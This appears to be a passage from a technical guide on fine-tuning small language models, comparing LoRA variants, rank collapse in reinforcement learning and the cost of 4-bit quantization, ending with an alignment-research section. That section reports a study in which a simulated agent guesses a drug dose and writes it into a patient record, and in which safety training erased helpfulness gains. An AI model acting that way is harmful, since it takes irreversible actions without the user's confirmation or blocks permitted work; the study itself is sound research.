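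Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, reached the opposite conclusion and told readers to stop using LoRA for this kind of reinforcement learning. They started from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that Tina also used and trained it on 17,400 mathematics problems, with eight answers per prompt and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for every method. These are their average scores on six sets of mathematics problems:

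| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 40.5% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% |
| Full-parameter training | 44.9% |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6% |

DoRA (weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation) is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the length and direction of each weight-matrix column independently. The adapter changes only the direction, and another trained number sets the length. Suppose a column is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the adapter's correction turns it into (6, 8). LoRA would use (6, 8). DoRA divides it by its length, 10, and multiplies it by the trained length. If the trained length is still at its initial value of 5, the column returns to (3, 4). DoRA adds few parameters but takes longer to train than LoRA.

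The main weakness of the comparison is that both methods used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁵. If the best rate for LoRA is ten times the best rate for full-parameter training, at least one of them had a poor setting. If 10⁻⁵ suits full-parameter training, LoRA needed about 10⁻⁴, but Yin and colleagues tested other rates only for LoRA, and only lower ones. Even that check is doubtful, because one of its two rows exactly repeats the results of a different method. If 10⁻⁵ suits LoRA instead, full-parameter training still did better at a rate ten times too high, which would strengthen the case against LoRA.

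The reported averages don't match the six scores printed beside them. Plain averages of those scores are 36.6 before training, 36.6 with LoRA at rank 32, 38.8 with full-parameter training and 40.6 with DoRA. The order is the same and the gaps between methods hardly change, but LoRA no longer improves on the starting model. The lack of improvement after 1,024 training steps looks more like the result of a bad setting than a limit of LoRA, since Wang and colleagues got a clear gain from the same starting model at the same rank.

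The gaps are also small compared with the noise. Rank 16 beat rank 32, which is hard to explain by capacity. LoRA scored 42.5 with the study's main training algorithm and 40.5 with ordinary GRPO. Yin and colleagues say this two-point difference is not statistically significant, but they treat the 2.4-point difference between LoRA and full-parameter training as a finding. DoRA's advantage over LoRA shrank from 4.1 points to 0.2 on a 7-billion-parameter model, and they didn't run full-parameter training at that size.

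In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) tested whether tuning can account for a gap of this size. They trained models with 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using up to 15 random seeds per condition. At conventional learning rates fixed in advance, full-parameter training beat LoRA by two to three percentage points when the models trained on labels alone. They then used the same search to choose each method's learning rate on one of their two model types, and the gap shrank to within a margin they had set before the runs. The experiment shows that the choice of learning rate can create a gap about as large as the one Yin and colleagues reported, although labelling prompts with a small model is a very different task from mathematical reasoning.

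### Rank collapse

The more serious contrary result is that a higher rank can ruin a run. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained the Qwen3 8B base model with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath. Accuracy was roughly steady at low ranks and then fell almost to zero:

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

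At low rank, these results support Thinking Machines Lab. Full-parameter training scored 77.3 per cent, slightly below the rank-1 adapter with the same random seed. DoRA scored 84.0 per cent with that seed, but over three seeds it averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 73.2 for full-parameter training. The standard deviations were about 11 and 8 points, so differences of a few points between methods mean little. The collapse is much too large to be chance, and part of the pattern appeared again with a second seed. Rank 64 worked with batches of 64 answers (73.8 per cent) but failed with batches of 128 (8.6 per cent), and rank 256 failed at every batch size.

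Larger batches hurt low ranks as well. Kazakov and Javat made one pass through the data in every run, so raising the batch size from 64 to 256 cut the number of updates from 674 to 168. Accuracy at rank 8 fell from 78.1 to 20.3 per cent. The rank-8 run was still improving when it ended, but the runs at rank 64 and above never began to learn.

The scores at the largest batch size are identical to the accuracies logged at the end of training, so the headline figures may measure performance on the training problems rather than on a separate test set. In a single pass, each problem is new to the model when it answers, so this wouldn't inflate the scores much.

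The evidence also comes from only one base model. Kazakov and Javat tried two others, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, but neither scored above 2.7 per cent on these problems with any LoRA setting. They suggest that models with less pre-training respond differently to adapters. A simpler explanation is that the problems were too hard for these models to earn rewards, in which case we can learn little about adapters from these runs.

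Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at high rank, even with the same Qwen model. The protocols differ in several ways:

| | Thinking Machines Lab | Yin and colleagues | Kazakov and Javat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, base versions | 1.5B model already trained to reason | Qwen3 8B, base version |
| Problems | GSM8K, MATH, DeepMath | 17,400 mixed problems | hardest 5 per cent of DeepMath |
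| Answers per problem | 32 on MATH | 8 | 8 |
| Learning rate | best of several for each condition | 10⁻⁵ for all methods | 10⁻⁵ for all methods |
| Schedule | constant | constant | warm-up, then decay |

The first possible explanation for the failure at rank 128 is the learning rate. Kazakov and Javat used 10⁻⁵ at every rank and acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the boundary. They also found that training collapsed with every method when the rate was held constant at 10⁻⁵, which suggests that their runs were already close to the highest rate they could tolerate. But the lab's finding that the best rate hardly depends on rank counts against this explanation. If that finding held here, a rate that worked at rank 64 should have come close to working at rank 128.

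The difficulty of the problems may account for the rest. At a success rate of 2 per cent, 85 per cent of groups of eight answers are unanimous, compared with 52 per cent of groups of 32. Kazakov and Javat's runs therefore probably received less usable feedback early on, which would make them more vulnerable to a bad update. Group size can't be the whole explanation, though, because when they tried groups of 16, rank 256 rose only from 2.3 to 6.6 per cent. The most informative next experiment would be a sweep of learning rates at rank 128 on the same problems.

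Kazakov and Javat argue that the structure of the adapter matters more than its rank. They found that at rank 256, only about 18 directions in each weight matrix carried most of the update, so most of the extra capacity went unused. But the collapsed run at rank 256 spread its update over more directions than the working run at rank 64, so the number of directions doesn't predict which runs fail. DoRA's score declined gently as its rank rose, to 75.0 per cent at rank 64, but they didn't test it at the ranks where LoRA collapsed.

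Whichever explanation is right, someone with one GPU has little reason to use a rank above 32 for reinforcement learning. None of these studies found a reliable benefit from higher ranks, and one found a serious risk.

### Thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that trains far fewer parameters than a rank-1 adapter. Ordinary LoRA can't go that low, because even a rank-1 adapter needs a number for every row and column of each weight matrix. TinyLoRA freezes the strongest directions already in each matrix and trains only a short list of numbers that control how those directions are recombined. It can share the same list across every layer.

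They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, trying seven learning rates at each size and averaging the results over three seeds. The table shows its scores on GSM8K and its average score on six sets of math problems, including GSM8K.

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
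| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters recovered about two thirds of the average gain from full-parameter training, and training 196 recovered 87 per cent. The paper's best-known claim, that training 13 parameters raises GSM8K accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, is less secure. Its table lists this model's starting score as 88.2 per cent and gives 76.0 as the score of the smaller 3-billion-parameter version, so the real gain on GSM8K may be under four points. The scores for the untrained model and for full-parameter training also come from another group's paper, and differences in how the two groups tested their models could account for part of any gap.

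Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits. The GSM8K training used 7,500 problems with four answers each over three passes, so by the lab's count the rewards could have supplied 90,000 bits. Training needed almost none of that information, which suggests that it adjusted how the model used abilities it already had. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the knowledge from the start and that training changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. That fits Lyu's finding that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning can come from format.

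Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did much worse than reinforcement learning with adapters this small. With 13 parameters, SFT reached 83 per cent on GSM8K, while GRPO reached 91. SFT doesn't separate the details that matter in an example answer from the many that don't, so the adapter needs enough capacity to learn them all.

The result also depends on the model. Qwen needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama for the same score, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether a tiny adapter could teach a model something new.

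Yin and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning needs a minimum adapter size, because rank 1 and several smaller methods did badly in their tests. TinyLoRA makes such a general minimum unlikely. Unlike Yin and colleagues, Morris and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each adapter size, but the two studies also started from different models. Yin and colleagues' model had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, so the easiest improvements may have been used up, and the remaining ones may have needed a larger change.

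### What the model forgets

Two models that perform equally well on the target task can still differ on other tasks, because fine-tuning can damage abilities that the training data doesn't exercise. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics and found that LoRA learned less than full-parameter training but also forgot less of what the base model could do. According to the summary by Alderete and colleagues, adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full-parameter training in both further pre-training and instruction tuning, while rank 256 closed the gap only in instruction tuning. Thinking Machines Lab also accepts that LoRA falls behind when the data resemble pre-training.

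LoRA may both learn less and forget less than full-parameter training because it changes the model less. A fair test of forgetting therefore compares two models that have learned the target task equally well.

Shuttleworth and colleagues made such a comparison in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence*, using six classification tasks and RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. LoRA and full-parameter training reached similar accuracy but changed the weights differently. Any weight matrix can be broken down into singular directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along each one. LoRA added strong new directions nearly at right angles to all the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions and showed that they cause forgetting.

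This is consistent with Biderman and colleagues' findings, because LoRA can forget less overall and still have its own way of forgetting, which a test of the target task won't detect. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found intruder dimensions in LoRA versions of Llama 2 7B trained on mathematics and code, so the pattern isn't limited to small models and simple tasks. Morris and colleagues cite work by Shenfeld and others that found reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT.

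Kazakov and Javat report one case in which full-parameter training did worse than LoRA. Their fully trained model scored 77.3 per cent on the hard DeepMath problems but only 1.35 per cent on recent AIME problems, where a rank-16 adapter scored 9.95 per cent. They suggest that full-parameter training is more brittle under sparse rewards. A simpler explanation is that the learning rate was too high, since they used the same rate as for LoRA, ten times what Hugging Face chose for full-parameter training. They tested only one fully trained model this way, on 60 problems.

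### Settings to start from

These settings draw on the studies in this section and suit models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. DPO needs lower learning rates than SFT, as discussed in the DPO section.

| Setting | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with adapters | all | all |
| Rank | 16, or up to 256 for very large datasets | 8 to 32 |
| α | 32 | 32 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Schedule | constant | warm-up over the first 10 per cent, then decay |
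| Batch | up to 32 examples | about 64 answers |

Hugging Face recommends rank 256 for SFT in general, which is often excessive on a single GPU. By the capacity estimate, rank 16 has room for tens of millions of answer tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model, while at rank 256 the adapter and its optimizer state take up about 11 GB. For GRPO, Hugging Face suggests ranks from 1 to 32. Rank 1 often works, but ranks of 8 to 32 use little extra memory and leave some margin in case the one-bit argument underestimates the capacity needed.

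The learning rate deserves the most attention. Rates three times higher and three times lower are worth trying before the main run. Short runs favour higher rates, so the best rate in a 50-step trial may be too high for a run of 1,000 steps. If two rates perform about equally, the lower one is safer. DoRA is worth trying if there is time to spare, but its advantage over LoRA is too uncertain to make it the default. In Kazakov and Javat's runs at rank 16, DoRA took 15.6 hours, compared with 12.4 for LoRA.

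### Testing whether a run has lost quality

The adapter, the settings or the data could be at fault for a disappointing result. The most useful check is to repeat the run with four times the rank and the same learning rate and α. The lab found learning curves at different ranks to be almost identical at the start of training. If the higher-rank run later pulls ahead, the smaller adapter was running out of capacity. If the curves stay together, more capacity won't help, and the learning rate or the data is a more likely cause. In reinforcement learning, the second run should stay at or below rank 64, because a collapse at higher rank wouldn't help explain the original result.

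The training log can reveal instability. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, studied PiSSA and MiLoRA, two variants that start the adapter from parts of the original weights instead of from zero. Both do well in SFT but collapse in reinforcement learning, where the gradient norm and the drift between successive versions of the model were much higher than with standard LoRA. If both measures rise while the reward falls, the user should go back to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate.

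The user can measure the gap by running both methods on a smaller model from the same family. A 24 GB card has enough memory for full-parameter training of a model with about 1 billion parameters. Each method needs its own learning-rate search, which starts about ten times lower for full-parameter training. The gap won't be exactly the same on the larger model. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need smaller updates to get close to full-parameter performance, so in reinforcement learning the gap may be wider on the small model.

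The final scores should come from problems not used in training or in choosing the settings, and from a few tests of unrelated abilities to catch forgetting. Alderete and colleagues show why tests outside the training data matter. On prompts that resembled the training data, their trained classifiers beat an 8-billion-parameter model that had only been given instructions. But they wrongly flagged 27 to 66 per cent of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the larger model.

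Small losses are hard to detect. On a test of 500 questions with accuracy around 80 per cent, the standard error of a single score is 1.8 points, so a real two-point gap between two models can easily vanish or double by chance. Variation between training runs adds more noise. In a simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues, which Alderete and colleagues cite, comparing one run of each method missed about three in four real improvements and produced a false one about one time in ten. Three seeds for each method would be a better minimum. With only one, a difference of two or three points is not a reason to prefer either method.

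## What 4-bit weights cost in quality and speed

LoRA can fall short of full-parameter training even when the frozen weights stay in 16 bits. Rounding those weights to 4 bits can lower quality in three more ways. The model is worse before training starts, because nearly every weight is slightly wrong. Training may then improve the model less than it would in 16 bits. Merging the adapter or converting the weights to another format afterward may also make the finished model behave differently from the one that was trained.

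### Before and after training

*QeRL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on quantized models, measures the first two losses. NVIDIA researchers co-wrote the study, which promotes the company's own 4-bit format, NVFP4. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models before and after GRPO. The LoRA runs used rank 32.

| Weights and training | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
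|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, full-parameter training | 61.2% | 84.4% | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| 16-bit, LoRA | 61.2% | 76.1% | 76.3% | 88.1% |
| NF4, LoRA (QLoRA) | 57.5% | 76.1% | 70.5% | 85.0% |
| MXFP4, LoRA | 59.8% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 86.4% |
| NVFP4, LoRA | 59.4% | 83.3% | 73.4% | 88.5% |
| NVFP4, LoRA and added noise (QeRL) | 59.4% | 83.7% | 73.4% | 90.8% |

Rounding to NF4 lowered the 3B model's score by 3.7 points before training and the 7B model's by 5.8. After training, the 3B model tied with 16-bit LoRA, while the 7B model was still 3.1 points behind. Both NF4 models gained more from training than their 16-bit counterparts, so the second loss didn't appear here.

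Part of every gain in the table may come from learning the answer format. QeRL's prompt requires the answer inside special tags, and its starting score of 76.3 for the 7B model is far below the 88.2 that Morris and colleagues list for a Qwen2.5 model of that size. The 90.8 per cent in the last row is also uncertain, because QeRL reports a gain of 13.5 points beside it and a lead of 1.7 points over 16-bit LoRA, and both figures imply a score of 89.8.

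NF4 may reduce accuracy less in bigger models. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 100 GRPO steps with NF4 weights and again with 16-bit weights. On GSM8K, the NF4 version scored 91.7 per cent and the 16-bit version 92.1. On MATH-500, they scored 77.0 and 78.6. Verma first claimed a 6.7-point lead for the 16-bit version on AIME, based on a single test, but retracted the claim when the average of four tests put NF4 2.5 points ahead. These results make a large loss from NF4 unlikely, but they can't rule out a loss of a point or two.

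### Why NF4 is slow, and what NVFP4 changes

NF4 slows generation, even though smaller weights give the card less to read. Its 16 levels don't match any number format that a GPU can multiply, so the software has to unpack each 4-bit code and look up its value in a table before multiplying, and it repeats this for every new token. According to *QeRL*, QLoRA slows generation by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and whole GRPO steps ran at 0.7 to 0.9 times the speed of 16-bit LoRA. SFT and DPO should slow down less, because they process thousands of tokens each time they unpack a matrix.

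NVFP4 replaces NF4's irregular levels with 4-bit floating-point numbers: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Software can convert these to 16-bit numbers quickly, without a lookup table, and NVIDIA's Blackwell cards can multiply them directly. Every block of 16 weights has an 8-bit scale, and each matrix also has one 32-bit scale. That comes to 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits per weight, compared with 4.127 for NF4.

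NVFP4's levels are no more accurate than NF4's. In the earlier example of a block whose largest weight is 0.14, NVFP4 stores 0.012, 0.053 and 0.120 as about 0.012, 0.047 and 0.140, while NF4 stores them as 0.011, 0.047 and 0.101. NVFP4 benefits from its smaller blocks, because one unusually large weight reduces the precision of only 15 others, compared with 63 in NF4. MXFP4, a related format, is coarser than NVFP4 because it uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales.

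On one H100 generating eight answers at a time, NVFP4 raised the 7B model's generation speed from 1,641 to 2,092 tokens a second and doubled the 32B model's, from 344 to 688. The 3B model's speed hardly changed. Whole training steps were at most 1.5 times as fast as with 16-bit LoRA, although the paper's closing section gives a speedup of more than 2 times. The 32B model also trained on a single 80 GB card, where 16-bit LoRA ran out of memory. These results come from speed tests, but the study used eight H100s to train the models whose accuracy it reports.

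Speed also depends on the software. Verma planned to use NVFP4 on an H100 but found that vLLM's code for it needed a Blackwell card. On the H100, vLLM expanded the 32B model to 16 bits as it loaded, which takes about 64 GB of memory. QeRL avoided this by using a different GPU routine called Marlin. Checking memory use just after loading shows whether the weights are still in 4 bits.

### Does rounding noise help?

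*QeRL* also claims that rounding improves reinforcement learning. Training can reinforce only the answers a model produces. Rounding errors flatten the model's probabilities, so it picks unlikely tokens more often, and some of the resulting answers may be better. Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, was higher in the 4-bit models. QeRL then adds more random noise, which it reduces as training goes on.

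On GSM8K, rounding weights to 4 bits did not by itself produce the consistent advantage over 16-bit models that the paper claims. Of the six 4-bit runs without added noise, only two beat 16-bit LoRA, both using NVFP4. One NF4 run tied, and the other three runs did worse. Among the 7B models, the formats that hurt the starting model least gave the best trained models. If rounding errors were useful, one would expect the opposite. NVFP4 and MXFP4 also had an advantage over NF4 because the researchers calibrated them on 256 samples of reasoning text.

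On harder mathematics, NVFP4 without added noise averaged 1.3 points more than 16-bit LoRA at 7 billion parameters, 0.3 more at 14 billion and 0.8 less at 32 billion. Adding noise changed the NVFP4 averages by −0.6, +1.5 and +4.2 points, respectively. If noise helps, the benefit comes mainly from the added noise rather than from quantization, and adding noise doesn't require 4-bit weights. The result tables include no 16-bit run with the same noise added, so they don't show whether 16-bit LoRA would benefit as much.

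The 4-bit runs also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twice that of 16-bit LoRA, because the researchers found that 16-bit runs collapsed at higher rates. They describe QeRL's advantage as marginal when both used the lower rate.

Higher entropy can also be a sign that rounding has damaged the model. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues used 8-bit arithmetic for training as well as generation. Entropy surged after about 100 steps because the model had begun to write garbled text, and accuracy fell. Rounding errors had distorted the probability ratios that GRPO clips, so training often failed to penalise the garbled answers. By contrast, *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that rounding a model's outputs to 16 bits biases the same ratios towards lower entropy. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*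 (2026), GRPO with NVFP4 training reached about the same reward as 16-bit training, with no gain from the rounding noise. These studies round different parts of the computation from QeRL, so they don't refute it directly, but they give no reason to expect a general benefit from rounding noise.

### Rounding before, during or after training

Kumar, Xu and colleagues (*The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) compared rounding the weights at several different points. They trained four Qwen3 base models on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five sets of competition and university-level questions. The scores are average rewards, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format.

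| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 16-bit | 0.164 | 0.212 | 0.451 | 0.473 |
| GRPO, 16-bit | 0.307 | 0.418 | 0.555 | 0.594 |
| Dr. GRPO, 16-bit | 0.287 | 0.389 | 0.541 | 0.584 |
| Training with 8-bit rounding | 0.242 | 0.325 | 0.443 | 0.496 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 0.240 | 0.382 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| GRPO, then 8-bit (bitsandbytes) | 0.222 | 0.366 | 0.528 | 0.579 |
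| GRPO, then 8-bit (AWQ) | 0.220 | 0.364 | 0.526 | 0.583 |
| GRPO, then 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | 0.223 | 0.369 | 0.527 | 0.581 |
| GRPO, then 4-bit (AWQ) | 0.225 | 0.366 | 0.533 | 0.574 |

The AWQ method uses sample text to decide which weights most need protection from rounding. In the row for training with 8-bit rounding, the software rounds the weights in every forward pass but applies the updates to an unrounded copy.

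No quantized model beat 16-bit GRPO, so these results give no evidence that rounding noise helps. QLoRA came within 0.001 of 16-bit GRPO at 4 billion parameters but was 0.038 behind at 8 billion. It did better than rounding a trained model to 4 bits at the three smaller model sizes but worse at the largest. The study has no 16-bit LoRA run, so we can't tell how much of QLoRA's shortfall comes from the adapter and how much from the rounding.

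In the table, rounding the trained models to 8 bits lowered their scores as much as rounding them to 4 bits, which is odd because 8-bit rounding is far more precise. Something else the rounded models had in common, such as the evaluation software, may explain part of the drop.

Training with 8-bit rounding did worst at every size except the smallest, and left the 4B model slightly below its untrained score. Kumar and colleagues blame the sudden introduction of rounding during reinforcement learning. But *QATFactory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result with NVFP4. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with simulated rounding averaged 2.7 points higher on five mathematics tests than one trained in 16 bits and rounded afterwards. Rounding during training can therefore work, but a user can't assume that it will, because the *QATFactory* runs used a different format,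 different problems and different software.

### Merging and exporting

QLoRA trains an adapter to work with one particular set of rounded weights. Keeping the adapter in a separate file and loading it on top of those same weights preserves the trained model, but makes it somewhat slower to run. In one test of an NVFP4 model, *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a separate adapter added 24 per cent to the time per generated token.

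Many users merge the adapter into the model instead. One way is to add it to the original 16-bit weights. But the adapter was trained with the 4-bit weights, so it may partly correct for rounding errors that the original weights don't have, and the merged model could be better or worse than the trained one. A safer way is to expand the 4-bit weights to 16 bits and add the adapter to those. This reproduces the trained model almost exactly, but the file is as large as the original 16-bit model.

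The worst option is to merge the LoRA adapter into the model's weights and then round them to 4 bits again. When Li and colleagues did this in NVFP4 with a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to sort bank customers' questions by topic, accuracy fell from 93.0 to 55.6 per cent. The largest loss across their tasks and rounding methods was 39 points.

Rounding the weights again after adding the adapter can wipe out most of the training, because adapters make small changes to a great many weights and each rounded weight already sits exactly on a permitted value. In the earlier block, NVFP4 stores the weight 0.053 as 0.047, and the next permitted value up is 0.070. If the adapter adds 0.004, the sum is 0.051, which rounds back to 0.047. The change would have to be about three times as large for the weight to round up to 0.070. The same reasoning applies to NF4, although Li and colleagues tested only NVFP4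 and MXFP4.

Kumar and colleagues' results show that rounding a 16-bit model after full-parameter training is less destructive. This is probably because its weights lie anywhere between the permitted values. Some are so close to a boundary that even a small change during training makes them round to a different value, so part of what the model learned survives.

There are several ways to get a merged 4-bit file without this loss:

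- *QA-LoRA* (2023) restricts the adapter so that it fits exactly into the offsets that integer formats store for each group of weights. NVFP4 and MXFP4 have no such offsets.
- Merge-aware training rounds the sum of weights and adapter in every forward pass, so the model learns with the rounding it will have later. Li and colleagues measured a merging loss of at most 0.2 points. The software that writes the file must round in the same way as the training software, and a slightly different rule cost about a point.
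- Scale-QLoRA, their own method, trains only the scale of each block and leaves the 4-bit codes alone, so merging changes nothing.

Exporting a model to another program can add further rounding. Many people run models on their own computers with llama.cpp, which has a 4-bit format called Q4_K. Xu and colleagues converted two Qwen models to this format without fine-tuning them first. The average score on a science test and a mathematics competition fell from 63.4 to 59.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 69.9 to 57.6 per cent for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Further training with simulated rounding recovered 1.8 and 6.9 points, respectively.

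### Testing the file that will be used

Because each of these steps can change the model, the final score has to come from the exact file that people will use, loaded in the program that will run it. Four scores on the same questions, with the same prompt format and sampling settings, show where any loss occurred:

1. the original model in 16 bits
2. the 4-bit model before training
3. the 4-bit model with its trained adapter attached
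4. the finished file in its final program

The drop from the first score to the second is the loss from rounding, and the rise from the second to the third is the gain from training. A drop from the third to the fourth comes from merging or export. If the fourth score is close to the second, the adapter's effect has probably been lost. Another run with 16-bit LoRA is needed to tell whether training recovered less than it would have in 16 bits, but that run may fit on the card only with a smaller model of the same family.

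Test questions should exercise the ability that the model was trained for, because a quick multiple-choice test can miss nearly all of the damage from quantization. When Xu and colleagues rounded Qwen3.5-9B's weights and activations to NVFP4, its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 72.8 to 72.1 per cent. Its score on LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, fell from 82.3 to 63.7 per cent.

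A mismatch can also arise during GRPO if the program that generates answers rounds differently from the one that trains the model. When Verma stored the KV cache in 8 bits to save memory, the model's first choice of token differed about 40 per cent of the time, and generation was no faster. A difference that large suggests a software fault more than ordinary rounding, but the run would have continued without an error message.

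### When four bits are worth it

If a model fits on the card with 16-bit LoRA, there is little reason to use NF4. It costs some accuracy and slows GRPO down. The more useful comparison is between a large model in 4 bits and a smaller one that fits in 16. These pairs from *QeRL* were all trained with LoRA, and the 4-bit runs had no added noise:

| Test | Larger model, 4 bits | Smaller model, 16 bits |
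|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7B in NF4, 5.7 GB: 85.0% | 3B, 6.2 GB: 76.1% |
| Average of four harder tests | 14B in NVFP4, 10.6 GB: 40.5% | 7B, 15.2 GB: 35.7% |
| Average of four harder tests | 32B in NVFP4, 20.7 GB: 41.4% | 14B, 29.6 GB: 40.2% |

The larger model does better each time and uses less memory, though the last gap is small enough to be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues also conclude that a larger quantized model generally outperforms a smaller 16-bit one. Their closest pair nearly tied, however, with the 8B model scoring 0.556 with QLoRA and the 4B model scoring 0.555 with full-parameter GRPO.

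The larger model takes longer to train. Generating eight answers at a time, the 14B model in NVFP4 produced 1,091 tokens a second, while the 7B model in 16 bits produced 1,641. The 14B model would be slower still in NF4. For SFT and DPO, which don't generate text during training, the larger 4-bit model is usually the better choice. For GRPO, the choice depends on the time available, and a short trial of both models will show which is better after the same number of hours.

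## Using these tools for alignment research, and where they fall short

Most of the experiments so far measured success by mathematics scores. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, use the same software to study behaviour, such as whether a model checks with the user before doing something it can't undo. University researchers have trained small models to be cautious to see how long the caution lasts. They have also built models with a deliberate fault so they could study it.

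### Does caution survive later training?

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) asked whether DPO aimed only at helpfulness undoes an earlier round of DPO aimed at safety. Earlier studies of chatbots had found that later training easily undoes safety training, and Plaut expected the same.

The models in this study acted as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with tools such as a file manager. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a set of 144, and another language model simulated the tools so that mistakes would cause no real harm. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. In one, the user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and wrote it into the patient's record, scoring 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 out of 3 for safety. After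 safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

For the preference data, 27 models attempted every task, and two AI judges scored the 3,888 transcripts. Each pair consisted of two transcripts of the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points, which gave 10,000 to 13,400 pairs for each goal and judge. Half of the tasks were for training and half for testing, with a new split for each of three random seeds. Models were trained on one judge's scores and tested by the other judge, so a model couldn't do well by learning one judge's quirks.

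Plaut trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 14B, using adapters of rank 16 and 64. All four models scored poorly on safety at first because they tended to act at the first opportunity, so they had little caution to lose until Plaut trained them to be more cautious. Before the second round of training, Plaut merged the first adapter into the weights and started a new one, which made the safety-trained model the reference.

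Persistence compares the final model's safety score with those of a model trained only on helpfulness and a model trained only on safety. For example, if those two score 1.0 and 2.5, and a model trained on safety and then helpfulness scores 2.26, that model has kept (2.26 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0) = 0.84 of the safety gain. Plaut's average was also 0.84, at both values of β. The table gives the rank-16 results, and those at rank 64 were roughly the same.

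| Model | Safety kept, β = 0.05 | Safety kept, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The last two columns come from training in the opposite order, with helpfulness first and safety second. Safety training removed nearly all of the earlier helpfulness gain.

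Safety and helpfulness also traded off across all the trained models, with bigger gains in one accompanying bigger losses in the other (R² = 0.77). Training on both at once did not remove the tradeoff, even though the data included transcripts that scored well on both. But those combined datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, so a shortage of data may be the reason.

Plaut doesn't rule out a less interesting explanation for the main result, that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. The penalty for drifting from the reference model can't fully explain any such weakness, because it applied equally in the first round, which changed the models a great deal. A longer second round would help test whether the training was too weak.

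Another possible explanation is LoRA itself. Biderman and colleagues found that adapters forget less than full-parameter training, so full-parameter training on helpfulness might erase more of the caution. But runs in the opposite order also used adapters and lost nearly all their helpfulness, which is evidence against LoRA being the full explanation. Plaut wanted to check this with a small set of full-parameter experiments but didn't have the memory. Even Qwen 2.5 7B would need about 122 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, and Plaut's cards were 48 GB A6000s and A100s. Plaut relies instead on Thinking Machines Lab's finding that rank 64 nearly matches full-parameter training. That study didn't test DPO, so the full-parameter experiments are still needed.

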